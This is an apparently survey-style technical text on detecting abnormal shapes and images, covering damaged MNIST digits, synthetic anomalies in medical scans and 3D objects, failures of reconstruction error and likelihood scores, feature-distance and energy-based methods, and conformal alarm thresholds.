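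It is weaker for the two networks, which had the same design but trained on different images with different labels and could have learned different features. The convolutional network that read the digits lost 5.4 points on altered ones, yet a network of the same type was by far the best at detecting damage. These results don't show that a network has to read altered digits poorly to detect damage well. An evaluator could check this by training one network on LOCAL with two outputs, one for the digit and one for its condition.

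Castro and colleagues attribute the convolutional network's success to its handling of local features. Because its units share weights, what it learns from a break in one place can help it find one elsewhere, whereas a fully connected network has to learn much of this separately for each position. The four methods ranked in the same order when Castro and colleagues trained them to estimate stroke thickness on GLOBAL, another task that depends on local detail. The typical error was 0.28 pixels for the convolutional network and 0.47 for nearest neighbours.

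The labels also seem to matter a great deal. Castro and colleagues trained an InfoGAN, a model that generates images and can learn to separate the ways they vary, on the same mixture of digits but without labels. They gave it two on/off inputs that could have learned to represent swelling and fracture, but neither did. The result comes from a single trained model, so another might have succeeded.

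### Damage that the labels leave out

The convolutional network's score of 97.53% applies to swellings and fractures. A network can get that score without learning what a normal digit looks like, because it only needs features that separate these two kinds of damage from normal digits, such as an unusually broad spot or a narrow gap with a stroke end on each side.

A mirror-image 3 has strokes of ordinary width with no breaks, so the network could easily classify it as normal. The same is true of a 4 with an extra stroke or an 8 with a missing loop. The network might even miss fractures that differed enough from those in training, which always came in threes and were 1.5 pixels thick.

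To test whether a detector recognises kinds of damage it wasn't trained on, an evaluator could train it on normal and fractured digits, test it on normal and swollen ones, and then do the reverse. Comparing the results with those of a detector trained on both kinds would show how much accuracy is lost when one is missing. Castro and colleagues report only results with both kinds in training. The two new tests would still cover only two kinds of damage, so it would be worth adding mirrored digits and digits with missing strokes to the test data.

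The gap is more serious in medicine, because experts have to label the scans and nobody can collect examples of every disease. Naval Marimont and Tarroni argue in *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) that a detector trained on labelled abnormalities can't be expected to find kinds that nobody labelled.

Labels can also be incomplete within a single scan. In *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation*, Baugh, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe a brain in which a tumour had pushed a nearby fluid-filled cavity out of shape. Many of their models flagged both the tumour and the cavity. Only the tumour was labelled, so the scoring counted the correctly detected deformation as a false alarm.

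### Training on artificial abnormalities

When real examples of disease are scarce, researchers can add artificial damage to healthy scans. The program records where it adds the damage, so nobody has to label the scans by hand, and a network can learn to mark the damaged places. Researchers hope that if the artificial damage is varied enough, the network will also find real disease.

A common method is to blend in a patch from another healthy scan. Where the original brightness is x and the patch has brightness p, the new brightness is

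x′ = (1 − α)x + αp.

Naval Marimont and Tarroni draw α at random between 0.3 and 1 for each patch. If x is 0.6, p is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the result is 0.4. The network estimates α at every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), and this estimate is the abnormality score.

The performance measure was average precision. Precision is the share of flagged voxels that are truly abnormal, and average precision averages it over thresholds that catch more and more of the abnormal voxels. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of all voxels that are abnormal, which is usually tiny.

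They trained their first detector on box-shaped patches with hard edges. On abdominal scans with other kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, deformations and reflections, its average precision was 0.845. This fell to 0.740 when they added 60 scans in which noise faded gradually at its border. They take the drop as a sign that the detector relied on abrupt edges, which real disease often lacks. That seems likely, although damage that fades out is also fainter and may be harder for any detector to mark.

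They then varied the shape, edges and size of the training patches. The average precisions on the full set of test scans were:

| Training patches | Hard edges | Hard and smooth edges | Detectors combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 64 voxels | 0.740 | 0.681 | not reported |
| Varied shapes, 64 voxels | 0.817 | 0.721 | 0.881 |
| Varied shapes, 128 voxels | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.940 |

The varied shapes included spheres and irregular blobs, which a program drew by moving a round brush at random through three dimensions. They raised the average precision of the hard-edged detector from 0.740 to 0.817. Smooth edges lowered it at first, because the detector got worse at finding hard-edged damage while improving on the more difficult cases. With larger patches, smooth edges helped. (The last row also includes a small change in how the detector scanned the images.)

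All these figures come from artificial damage that Naval Marimont and Tarroni made or chose themselves. The 2022 Medical Out-of-Distribution challenge was a more independent test, because its organisers kept the test scans secret and included real disease. Naval Marimont and Tarroni's detector came first overall but fourth at locating abnormalities in brain scans, possibly because they had tuned it on abdominal scans. The test also included artificial damage, and the organisers returned only overall scores, so we can't tell how much real disease the detector found.

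*nnOOD* (2022) gives more direct evidence about real disease by comparing several kinds of artificial damage on chest X-rays. Two simpler ways of pasting in patches didn't seem to help networks find medical abnormalities, but blending patches seamlessly into the image helped more. Even networks trained on the blended patches might not match one trained on labelled disease.

### Realistic damage or varied damage

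Artificial damage can imitate the defects that the user expects, or it can be as varied as possible. Ning, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-inspired Pseudo Anomaly Generation and Prototype Feature Guidance for 3D Anomaly Detection*, chose imitation. They work with scans of manufactured objects, stored as points on the surface, and make artificial bulges, dents, holes, cracks and bends. For a bulge centred at c, a point at position q moves to

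q + h exp(−‖q − c‖² / (2s²)) n,

where n is the direction straight out from the surface, h is the height of the bulge and s sets its width. A point at distance s from the centre moves about 61% as far as one at the centre. A negative h makes a dent.

The detector learns to predict how far each point has moved from its normal position, and the average predicted movement is the object's abnormality score. Its AUROC was 0.936 on Anomaly-ShapeNet, a collection of synthetic objects in 40 categories, and 0.789 on Real3D-AD, which contains scans of real objects. Real defects may be harder to find, but the lower score could also be because the Real3D-AD training scans cover the whole object, while most of the test scans cover only one side.

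Ning and colleagues also replaced their artificial defects with random changes to the points, which lowered the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.531 on real toy cars and from 0.968 to 0.783 on synthetic buckets. Changing the size of the artificial defects lowered the AUROC on real shells, from 0.808 at the standard size to 0.753 at half that size and 0.641 at five times the standard size.

These results show that realistic damage helps when the defects are of familiar kinds. Ning and colleagues chose their five kinds of damage because they are common in manufacturing and in these same test collections, so the tests provide little evidence about unexpected defects. Random noise is also a poor substitute for varied damage, because it is only one narrow kind of unrealistic damage.

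Baugh and colleagues argue that the artificial damage should be so varied that the model has to learn what healthy tissue looks like. If the damage imitates a particular disease, they say, the detector falls into "the same trap as supervised models", and its results no longer show how it would handle an unknown abnormality.

Their program blends in patches from similar scans or from a different part of the body, adds smooth noise, pulls tissue towards a point or pushes it away from one. A model trains on three of these five changes and learns to restore the healthy scan. There are ten ways to choose three from five, so they train ten models and average their results. At test time, places that the models change a lot are likely to be abnormal. The average precisions on real tumours and strokes, in per cent, include:

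| Method | Tumours, high contrast | Tumours, low contrast | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Pasted patches only (CutPaste) | 13.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Similar restoration model, no artificial damage | 17.3 | 25.4 | 25.7 |
| Varied damage to the scans | 58.7 | 41.6 | 47.3 |
| Varied damage to scans and to their compressed form | 68.3 | 53.1 | 48.6 |

The model trained on varied damage performed much better than a similar restoration model trained without artificial damage. Another team had trained the comparison model on a wide range of images, and Baugh and colleagues then trained it further on healthy scans. The first stage may explain some of its weakness, because a model that has learned to reproduce unhealthy tissue is less likely to correct it. The comparison with CutPaste is less informative because CutPaste works on flat slices and uses a different kind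 of network.

For the last row, Baugh and colleagues combined these models with others trained on damage to a compressed numerical version of each scan. This damage needn't resemble anything in an actual scan, but the models trained on it alone scored 53.6% on low-contrast tumours, compared with 41.6% for those trained on visible damage. This suggests that artificial damage can be useful without being realistic. However, the models trained on compressed damage could also use scans at twice the resolution in each direction, which may explain part of the gain, and they did worse on strokes.

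Some single models did beat the full set of ten on high-contrast tumours, which appear bright. Baugh and colleagues suggest that bright artificial patches happened to resemble these tumours. But choosing the right model requires labelled tumours, and that model could be a bad choice for another disease.

A factory that knows its usual defects has good reason to train a detector on imitations of them, while a hospital that wants to catch unexpected abnormalities has more reason to train on varied damage. To compare the two methods directly, researchers could leave one kind of defect, such as cracks, out of both sets of training examples and then test the detectors on real cracks. Neither Ning and colleagues nor Baugh and colleagues report such an experiment.

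### Testing on kinds left out of training

*Many tasks make light work* (2023), which introduced most of the artificial changes that Baugh and colleagues use, trains each model on some kinds of artificial damage and uses the remaining kinds to decide when to stop training. This guards against a model that keeps improving on the training damage while getting worse at everything else. It also avoids using real disease to choose the settings, unlike the competing methods in the paper's comparison.

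Training a detector on more kinds of damage doesn't always improve it. The added variety can make the detector more sensitive to irregularities in general, which, according to the paper, is a problem if the healthy scans in use differ from those in training. For example, the detector could flag healthy people as abnormal because their scans came from a different scanner. In one of the paper's settings, the best results came from training on fewer kinds of damage and keeping more for validation.

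Baugh and colleagues also tested on the Advancing Anomaly Detection Dataset, in which the normal scans are edited too, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising traces of editing. Every normal abdominal scan contains a small artificial organ. In the abnormal scans, the organ has an added texture, has split in two, is in the wrong place or is missing.

On this test, Baugh and colleagues' new model had an average precision of 0.11% at marking abnormal regions, compared with 0.03% for random scores. One of their older models, which works on 2D slices, reached 1.45%. The new model was better at identifying slices that contained an abnormality, with an AUROC of 0.76. Baugh and colleagues suspect that its compression step, which another team had trained on ordinary scans, can't represent the unfamiliar organ well. If so, training on more varied damage would not be enough, because the detail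 is lost before it reaches the detector.

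## Detecting abnormal shapes from normal examples only

A detector can also train on normal examples alone, so nobody has to collect or imitate abnormal ones. This requires a definition of normal, a model of the inputs that meet it, and an abnormality score that rises as an input departs from them. The evaluator chooses the definition. The score is harder to get right because the training data doesn't show how an abnormal input should score. Most detectors base the score on the model's uncertainty, its error in reconstructing the input, the likelihood it assigns to the input, or the input's distance from normal examples.

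### Training on thin digits

Castro and colleagues tested uncertainty and reconstruction error as ways to detect abnormal digits in GLOBAL. They defined normal as a stroke thickness below 3 px and removed all thicker digits from the training data. They then tested on digits of every thickness, grouped into bins 0.5 px wide to see how the scores changed with thickness. The detectors received only images, not the thickness rule.

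The first detector was a LeNet-5 digit classifier with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, normally only during training. Here it stays on during testing, and the same image goes through the network many times. Each run gives slightly different class probabilities, and the score measures how much the runs disagree:

score = H(average class probabilities) − average of H(class probabilities in each run).

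H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is high when the probabilities are spread over several classes. Suppose one run gives 90% to "3" and 10% to "8", and another gives the reverse. The average is 50% for each class, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each run has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If both runs give 50% to each class, the score is 0. The average prediction is equally uncertain in both cases, but the runs differ only in the first, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

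The score was clearly higher for digits thicker than about 5 px, but it didn't jump at 3 px, and its AUROC was only 0.67. A likely reason is that the network had learned to tell digits apart. A thick 3 is still easy to recognise, and if all the runs recognise it, the score is low even if the stroke is unusual.

The second detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then redraws it from the compressed version. This one compressed each digit to 10 numbers. The score was the reconstruction error, the difference between the original image and the redrawn one. This error rose more steeply with thickness and had an AUROC of 0.85. Castro and colleagues also measured the redrawn digits and found that thick digits consistently came out thinner than the originals, as if the autoencoder had moved them towards its training examples.

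Neither detector could reasonably have reached an AUROC of 1, because digits with 2.9 px and 3.1 px strokes have different labels here but look almost the same. Leaving out test digits with strokes between 2.5 and 3.5 px would show how well the detectors identify digits that are clearly too thick.

### Thickness or ink?

A thick digit also contains more ink, so the autoencoder has more to get wrong. Suppose it gets 10% of a digit's bright pixels wrong at any thickness. A stroke 40 px long and 2 px wide has 80 bright pixels, so 8 are wrong. At a width of 6 px, it has 240 bright pixels, so 24 are wrong. The total error triples even though the autoencoder gets the same proportion of each stroke wrong.

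Ink probably isn't the whole explanation, because the redrawn digits really were too thin. But Castro and colleagues report no control for the amount of ink, so we can't tell how much of the 0.85 comes from it. The simplest control would be to use the image's total brightness as the abnormality score. If that also had an AUROC of about 0.85, the autoencoder would have added nothing.

A better test would reverse the experiment, for example by training on digits thicker than 5 px and testing on thinner ones. The thin digits should then have the highest errors if reconstruction error measures unfamiliarity, and the lowest if it mostly measures the amount of ink.

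### Abnormal inputs that an autoencoder redraws well

Reconstruction error can detect an abnormal input only if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this often can't be assumed, because an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs that lie far from all the normal data.

The problem is easiest to see in a linear autoencoder, which can only compute weighted sums. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and the normal pairs lie between (0, 0) and (1, 1), close to the line where the two numbers are equal. An autoencoder that compresses each pair to one number learns to store the pair's position along the line, and reconstructs every pair as the nearest point on the line. The pair (0.5, 0.7), which is close to the normal data, has an error of about 0.14, while the extremely abnormal pair (100, 100)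 has an error of zero because it lies exactly on the line.

Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in non-linear autoencoders on tabular data and real images. According to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), which summarises their results, an autoencoder can reconstruct abnormal inputs by filling in between groups of normal examples or by extending a pattern beyond them. An autoencoder trained on digits with 1 px and 5 px strokes might therefore redraw 3 px strokes quite well, even if the evaluator defined them as abnormal.

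The autoencoder in the thickness experiment evidently didn't extend the pattern to thick strokes, possibly because it described each digit with only 10 numbers. One that used 100 might have redrawn thick digits more accurately and so detected them less well. An evaluator could check this by training autoencoders of several sizes, but choosing the best size would require abnormal examples.

### Why distance can get lost

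Scores based on a classifier can fail because the network discards the information needed to detect the abnormality. For example, a network could distinguish 0s, 1s and 8s only by counting loops. A normal 8 and a badly swollen 8 both have two loops, so they would have identical features, and no score computed from those features could separate them.

Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the extreme case feature collapse, in which a network maps its inputs to a small set of values. They want detectors to be distance-aware instead, a condition they take from earlier work by Liu and colleagues. A model is distance-aware if its predictions for an input x* provide a number

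u(x*) = v(average of ‖x* − x‖² over the training distribution),

where v is an increasing function. The further the input is from the training data, the higher u must be.

In a neural network, this takes two things. The last layer has to respond to distance, and the earlier layers have to preserve it. One way to guarantee the second is to require, for any two inputs x and y and some constant K ≥ 1,

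‖x − y‖ / K ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖,

where f(x) stands for the features of x. The lower limit prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper limit stops tiny changes from having huge effects.

Popescu and colleagues use Gaussian processes for the layers that respond to distance. These make predictions by comparing a new input with known ones, and their uncertainty rises as the similarity falls. In the simplest case, with one training input at distance d and a similarity of exp(−d²), the uncertainty is 1 − exp(−2d²). This is 0 at the training input, 0.39 at a distance of 0.5, 0.86 at 1 and practically 1 at 2. Beyond that it hardly rises, so it can be used to detect distant inputs but not to measure how far away they are.

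Preserving pixel distances helps only if abnormal inputs are far from normal ones in pixel distance. Fractured digits usually aren't, which probably also explains why nearest neighbours detected damage so poorly even with labelled examples. Detecting small breaks requires a distance that gives them more weight than ordinary differences in handwriting.

### Swelling digits by increasing amounts

Popescu and colleagues tested their model and three others on increasingly swollen digits, after all four had been trained on ordinary MNIST digits. They applied the Morpho-MNIST swelling to the first 500 test digits, with a strength of 3 and a radius that rose from 3 to 14. If the radius is in pixels of the 28 by 28 grid, then by the swelling formula a 4 px stroke would grow to about 5 px at the smallest radius and 15 px at the largest. The largest swellings would then cover a good part of the image,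 and many of those digits may be unreadable.

For each model, Popescu and colleagues plotted the model's own measure of unfamiliarity and its predictive entropy against the radius. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the class probabilities, which shows how uncertain the model's prediction of the digit is. As the swellings grew, all four models' own measures indicated steadily greater unfamiliarity, but predictive entropy stayed flat or fell in two of the models, OVA-DM and DUQ. Judged by entropy alone, these two models' predictions would have appeared as certain for grossly swollen digits as for normal ones, or even more certain.

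The choice of score also mattered for other unfamiliar images. OVA-DM's own measure separated handwritten digits from the printed letters of notMNIST perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, while its predictive entropy reached only 0.73. In the new model, predictive entropy did better, at 0.92 compared with 0.82 for the model's own measure. So a model can contain enough information to detect an abnormal input and still fail because the evaluator uses the wrong score.

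The swelling test has the same weakness as the thickness experiment, because larger swellings add ink. It also shows how the average score changes, but not how many swollen digits a user would catch, which an AUROC at each radius would show.

Popescu and colleagues also rotated a 6, which avoids the problem of changing the amount of ink. The models' own measures indicated more uncertainty at angles of roughly 40 to 160 degrees and 240 to 320 degrees. Between these ranges, the measures moved back towards their original level, as they should, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. A good abnormality score shouldn't keep rising with the severity of a change that leads to another normal shape.

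### Likelihood and simple images

A more direct approach is to model how common each kind of image is. A density model gives every possible image a number, called its likelihood. Training raises the likelihood of the training images, so abnormal images should have a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that images unlike the training data can have a higher likelihood under a model than images like the training data. They used Glow, a network that turns images into simple random noise by an invertible function, which allows likelihoods to be computed exactly. The results are in bits per pixel value, which is −log₂(likelihood) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

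| Training images | Test images | Bits per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST, held out | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST digits | 1.83 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | CIFAR10, held out | 3.46 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.39 |

The model trained on clothing gave digits a much higher likelihood than it gave clothing. The gap was about 1.125 bits per pixel, or 882 bits over 784 pixels, so a typical digit had about 2⁸⁸² times the likelihood of a typical piece of clothing. A detector that flagged low-likelihood images would do worse than chance here. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other kinds of density model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood, so the pattern doesn't hold in both directions.

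*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) gives an explanation similar to the problem of ink. Likelihood depends strongly on an image's complexity, and simple images get high values even if they are unlike the training data. The paper corrects for this with a separate estimate of each image's complexity, such as the size of its compressed file. With this correction, likelihood detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best methods of the time, or better.

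This matters for altered shapes because some kinds of damage make an image simpler. A digit with a missing stroke has less detail, so its uncorrected likelihood could easily be higher than that of a whole digit, making it appear more normal. A digit with three fractures has more edges, and its likelihood might fall for that reason alone.

Another proposed test flags an input if its likelihood is unusually high or unusually low compared with normal examples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that the most likely single image can be one that practically never occurs. For example, if each of an image's 784 pixels is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most likely image has 0 in every pixel, but nearly all the images drawn lie at a distance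 of about √784 = 28 from it. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases from the 2018 paper, but it will miss any abnormal image whose likelihood is close to the usual value for normal examples.

### Why an exact likelihood isn't enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that likelihood can fail to detect anomalies even if the model is exactly right, because likelihood depends on how one chooses to describe the data. By their argument, better models alone would not guarantee detection, although these proposals could suggest that likelihood would work if the models were better.

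If an invertible function f changes the description from x to f(x), the density changes according to

density at f(x) = density at x ÷ |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Suppose the density of digits is 0.4 per px at a stroke thickness of 2 px and 0.25 per px at 4 px, so the thicker digit seems less normal. If we instead measure thickness by its natural logarithm, we have to divide each density by the slope of the logarithm, which is 1/2 at 2 px and 1/4 at 4 px. The densities become 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, so the thinner digit now seems less normal, even though the digits are the same.

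We can even remove the differences in density completely by describing each digit by the percentage of digits that are thinner than it. The values are then spread evenly from 0 to 100, so neither low likelihood nor the typicality test can single out any digit. Le Lan and Dinh show that a similar change of description exists for data with many dimensions, under mild conditions, and that other changes can produce any desired ranking.

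Le Lan and Dinh argue from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, the decision about what is abnormal shouldn't depend on how the data are described. Anyone who rejects this principle, for instance by saying that pixels are the right description, is making a substantive assumption that needs a defence. They conclude that people who build detectors should state such assumptions openly.

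Two more recent papers defend likelihood. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the best possible score if the abnormal inputs are spread evenly over the space. The best score for separating two known distributions is the ratio of the abnormal density to the normal density, so if the abnormal density is constant, only the normal density affects the ranking.

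The proof doesn't contradict Le Lan and Dinh, because whether inputs are "spread evenly" also depends on how they are described. For example, inputs spread evenly over thickness in pixels are not spread evenly over the logarithm of thickness. The assumption of an even spread is also unrealistic for damaged shapes in pixel space, since images drawn evenly from all possible pixel values look like television static.

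Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, attribute the earlier failures to the properties of pixel space. They compute likelihoods from the features of networks pretrained on other images, and report results comparable to the best current methods. This is good evidence that likelihood can be useful when the images are described by suitable features. But choosing the features means assuming which differences matter, and features that don't capture small breaks in a stroke would make the likelihood insensitive to them.

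### Distance in feature space

A simpler detector can use such features without a large density model. PaDiM passes normal images through a trained network and records the features at each position in the image. For each position, it computes their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score for new features y is based on the Mahalanobis distance M, where

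M² = (y − μ)ᵀ (Σ + εI)⁻¹ (y − μ).

I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. With a single feature, M is essentially the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 among normal images. A value of 12 is one standard deviation from the mean if the standard deviation is 2, but four if it is 0.5. A large difference therefore raises the score less when the feature varies a lot among normal images.

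*A Principled Approach to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Myles, Baugh and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.936 for PaDiM on LOCAL, a strong result for a detector trained without damaged digits.

### Inferring which change produced the input

Myles and colleagues' method estimates both how unusual an input is and how it was changed. They assume that every observed image y is a normal image h altered by some change f with settings x, so y = f(h, x). The method then searches for the most plausible settings. If the change is invertible, undoing it also gives an estimate of the original image.

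For the digits, the change is the Morpho-MNIST swelling, and the settings are its centre and its strength γ. Fractures are deliberately left out. Each possible explanation has an energy, and a lower energy means a more plausible explanation:

E = −log p(h) + log |det J| − log p(x).

- The first term is the normality term. It is high if the image still looks abnormal after the detector has undone the supposed swelling. Myles and colleagues calculate it almost as PaDiM does, from features of the network DINOv2.
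- The second is the volume term. J describes how f stretches or squeezes the space of images, so this is the same correction for a change of description that Le Lan and Dinh use.
- The third is the change term, which is high if the supposed change is improbable. Myles and colleagues assume that strong swellings are rarer than weak ones in such a way that this term equals γ plus a constant.

This example uses made-up numbers and leaves out the volume term. Suppose an ordinary digit has a normality term of 30 and a swollen one has 50. If the detector is set for no swelling (γ close to 1), the swollen digit's energy is 50 + 1 = 51. If it is set to undo a swelling of strength 7, the normality term falls to 30 and the energy is 30 + 7 = 37. The second setting explains the digit better because it gives a lower energy, but 37 is still higher than the ordinary digit's 30 + 1 = 31, so the swollen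 digit gets a raised abnormality score. No swelling can explain a fractured digit, so its normality term stays high at every setting.

Myles and colleagues trained a convolutional network on artificial swellings to estimate the settings. Its average error in locating the centre of a swelling was 0.87 px, compared with 5.18 px for searching directly for the settings with the lowest energy.

They then removed terms from the energy to see what each contributes. The AUROCs were:

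| Score | Swollen digits | Fractured digits | All of LOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.993 | 0.923 | 0.957 |
| Without the normality term | 0.994 | 0.610 | 0.799 |
| Without the change term | 0.989 | 0.924 | 0.956 |
| Normality term only | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| PaDiM | 0.953 | 0.920 | 0.936 |

The full score beats PaDiM, 0.957 to 0.936, and almost all of the gain comes from swollen digits. This is unsurprising, since the network trained on artificial swellings made by the same rule as those in the test. For swellings, the method is closer to training on artificial damage than to training on normal examples only.

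The fractures are a fairer test because the change model can't produce them. The detector still finds them with an AUROC of 0.923, but this is about the same as PaDiM's, so the method doesn't seem to make unexpected damage easier to find. Without the normality term, the AUROC falls to 0.610, not far above chance. An evaluator can therefore add knowledge about one kind of damage without losing the ability to detect another, but only if the score also measures how normal the image looks after the correction.

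The change term made very little difference on these digits. Most of the improvement on swellings came when Myles and colleagues added the volume term, which they have to approximate to keep the calculation stable.

The framework also makes implicit assumptions explicit, as Le Lan and Dinh ask. Ordinary likelihood is the special case in which nothing changes the image and all settings are equally probable. PaDiM is the case in which an abnormality adds normally distributed random amounts to the features. Myles and colleagues instead assumed that an abnormality can also multiply the features, and they adjusted the probabilities of the settings. The AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.952 on photographs of manufactured objects from MVTec AD, a standard collection for detecting defects, but only from 0.988 to 0.990 on surfaces such as fabrics.

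For brain scans, the supposed change is a patch of foreign texture with a variable outline. Across three sets of scans, the correlation between the estimated and true sizes of tumours and strokes ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. The estimated centre was within 4 pixels of the diseased area in 72% of the abnormal slices in the best set, but in only 29% in the set of strokes, many of which are small. Myles and colleagues didn't use the energy as the score because it would require an accurate density model of the brain. They instead used a simpler combination of the restoration error and the estimated patch, so the brain results don't test the three-term score.

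### Abnormal pancreases

In *Learning shape distributions from large databases of healthy organs*, Vétil, Abi-Nader and colleagues (2022) tested a detector of abnormal shapes on patients. To keep only the shape, they converted each CT scan into a mask that marks every voxel as inside or outside the pancreas. The brightness of the tissue therefore couldn't influence the result directly.

They started with scans of 2,606 patients with possible liver cancer and kept 1,200 with a healthy pancreas. A variational autoencoder, which compresses each input to a distribution instead of a single point, learned to compress the masks to 1,024 numbers and reconstruct them. During training, they randomly moved, rotated and rescaled the masks so that the network would learn mainly about shape. The abnormality score was the distance between a patient's compressed numbers and the average for healthy patients.

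The test data contained 80 normal pancreases and 144 that an expert radiologist had judged abnormal in shape, all from patients with pancreatic cancer. The AUROC was 0.654, and a sample of this size gives a 95% interval of about ±0.07, so the detector is probably better than chance but far from reliable. Vétil and colleagues tried 16 combinations of training-set size and number of compressed values and kept the one that did best on the test patients, which makes the published figure slightly optimistic.

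Unlike the thickness experiment, this study includes a control for size. Pancreas volume alone gave an AUROC of 0.51, practically chance, so differences in organ size don't explain the detector's modest success.

Vétil and colleagues then used some labelled patients to train a linear support vector machine on the compressed numbers. With 8 healthy and 15 abnormal examples, the AUROC rose to 0.790. When they tested each patient using a model trained on all the others, it reached 0.912. The compressed numbers may therefore contain much more information about disease than the distance from the average captures. That distance weights all the numbers equally, whereas a Mahalanobis distance would account for how widely each varies among healthy people.

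The normal and abnormal test scans came from different sources, which could also explain the improvement. The normal scans came from a public collection with its own reference masks. Vétil and colleagues made the masks for the abnormal scans with their own software, and a radiologist checked them. A classifier trained on labelled examples from both groups could learn to recognise the style of the masks, such as how smooth their edges are, instead of the disease.

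The same difference could have made the detector trained only on healthy patients look worse than it is. Its training masks came from the same software as the abnormal test masks, so the normal test masks might have differed from the training masks for reasons unrelated to the patients' health. Making all the masks with the same software would remove this difference, and using scans of healthy and ill patients from the same hospitals would remove most of the others.

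## Setting the alarm and separating harmless from abnormal change

An abnormality score only ranks inputs. To use a detector, you also have to choose a threshold, or alarm level, and a good AUROC doesn't supply one. Suppose a new scanner adds 10 to the score of every scan. The AUROC on its scans stays the same, but an alarm level chosen for the old scanner might now flag all of them.

### Choosing the level from normal examples

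Normal examples are enough to set an alarm level. The user keeps some of them out of training and scores them with the finished detector. These calibration examples have to be separate because detectors usually give lower scores to their own training examples, as when an autoencoder tends to redraw the digits it trained on better than new ones. An alarm level based on those low scores would cause too many false alarms.

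For a new input with score s and n calibration examples, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

A low p-value means that few normal examples score at least as high as the new input. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, the detector flags inputs with p ≤ 0.05. With 99 calibration examples, it flags an input if no more than four of them score at least as high.

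This works because a new normal input from the same source is one more normal example. Together with the 99 others it makes 100, and each is equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest and so on. The new one therefore has a 5% chance of being among the top five. This holds even for a useless score, which would miss abnormal inputs but wouldn't cause extra false alarms.

With n calibration examples, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so an alarm level of 5% needs at least 19 examples, 1% needs 99 and 0.1% needs 999.

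Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the user might have collected. If a particular set contains unusually low scores, the alarm level stays too low until the user recalibrates. If the target rate is α and the scores have no ties, the actual false alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

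With 100 calibration examples and a target of 10%, this formula gives an actual rate above 15% for about one calibration set in 18. With 1,600 examples, the rate will hardly ever exceed 12%. But if the target is 1%, the rate exceeds 1.5% about 3% of the time even with 1,600 examples. The relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), where nα is the number of calibration examples expected above the alarm level. This number is 10 in the first case, 160 in the second and only 16 in the third.

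Bates and colleagues also provide stricter p-values that keep the false-alarm rate at or below its target for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration examples, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. These larger p-values make the detector miss more abnormal inputs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are abnormal, and a detector classifies 97.5% of both abnormal and normal inputs correctly. Out of 100,000 inputs, 1,000 are abnormal, and the detector flags 975 of them. It also flags 2.5% of the 99,000 normal inputs, which is 2,475. Only 975 of the 3,450 alarms, or about 28%, are correct.

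The convolutional network that detected damage in LOCAL had an overall accuracy of about 97.5%. If it was equally accurate on normal and damaged digits, almost 99% of its alarms were correct, because two-thirds of the digits in LOCAL are damaged. Its alarms would be far less reliable if only one digit in a hundred were damaged.

In general, if a share π of inputs is abnormal, the detector catches a share c of them, and the false alarm rate is f, then

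share of alarms that are right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

In the example, catching every abnormal input would raise the share of alarms that are right only from 28% to 29%. Reducing the false alarm rate helps much more. Half the alarms would be right at a false alarm rate of about 1%, and 90% at about 0.11%. But setting a target of 0.11% requires more than 900 calibration examples, and meeting it reliably requires several thousand.

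*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) compares four collections of surveillance video in which the share of abnormal frames ranges from 5.9% to 82%. The paper gives this variation as one reason why an alarm level chosen for one collection works poorly on another. A higher share of abnormal frames doesn't by itself change the false alarm rate, but it raises the fraction of alarms that are correct. With the detector from the example, 71% of alarms would be correct at the lowest share and 99% at the highest.

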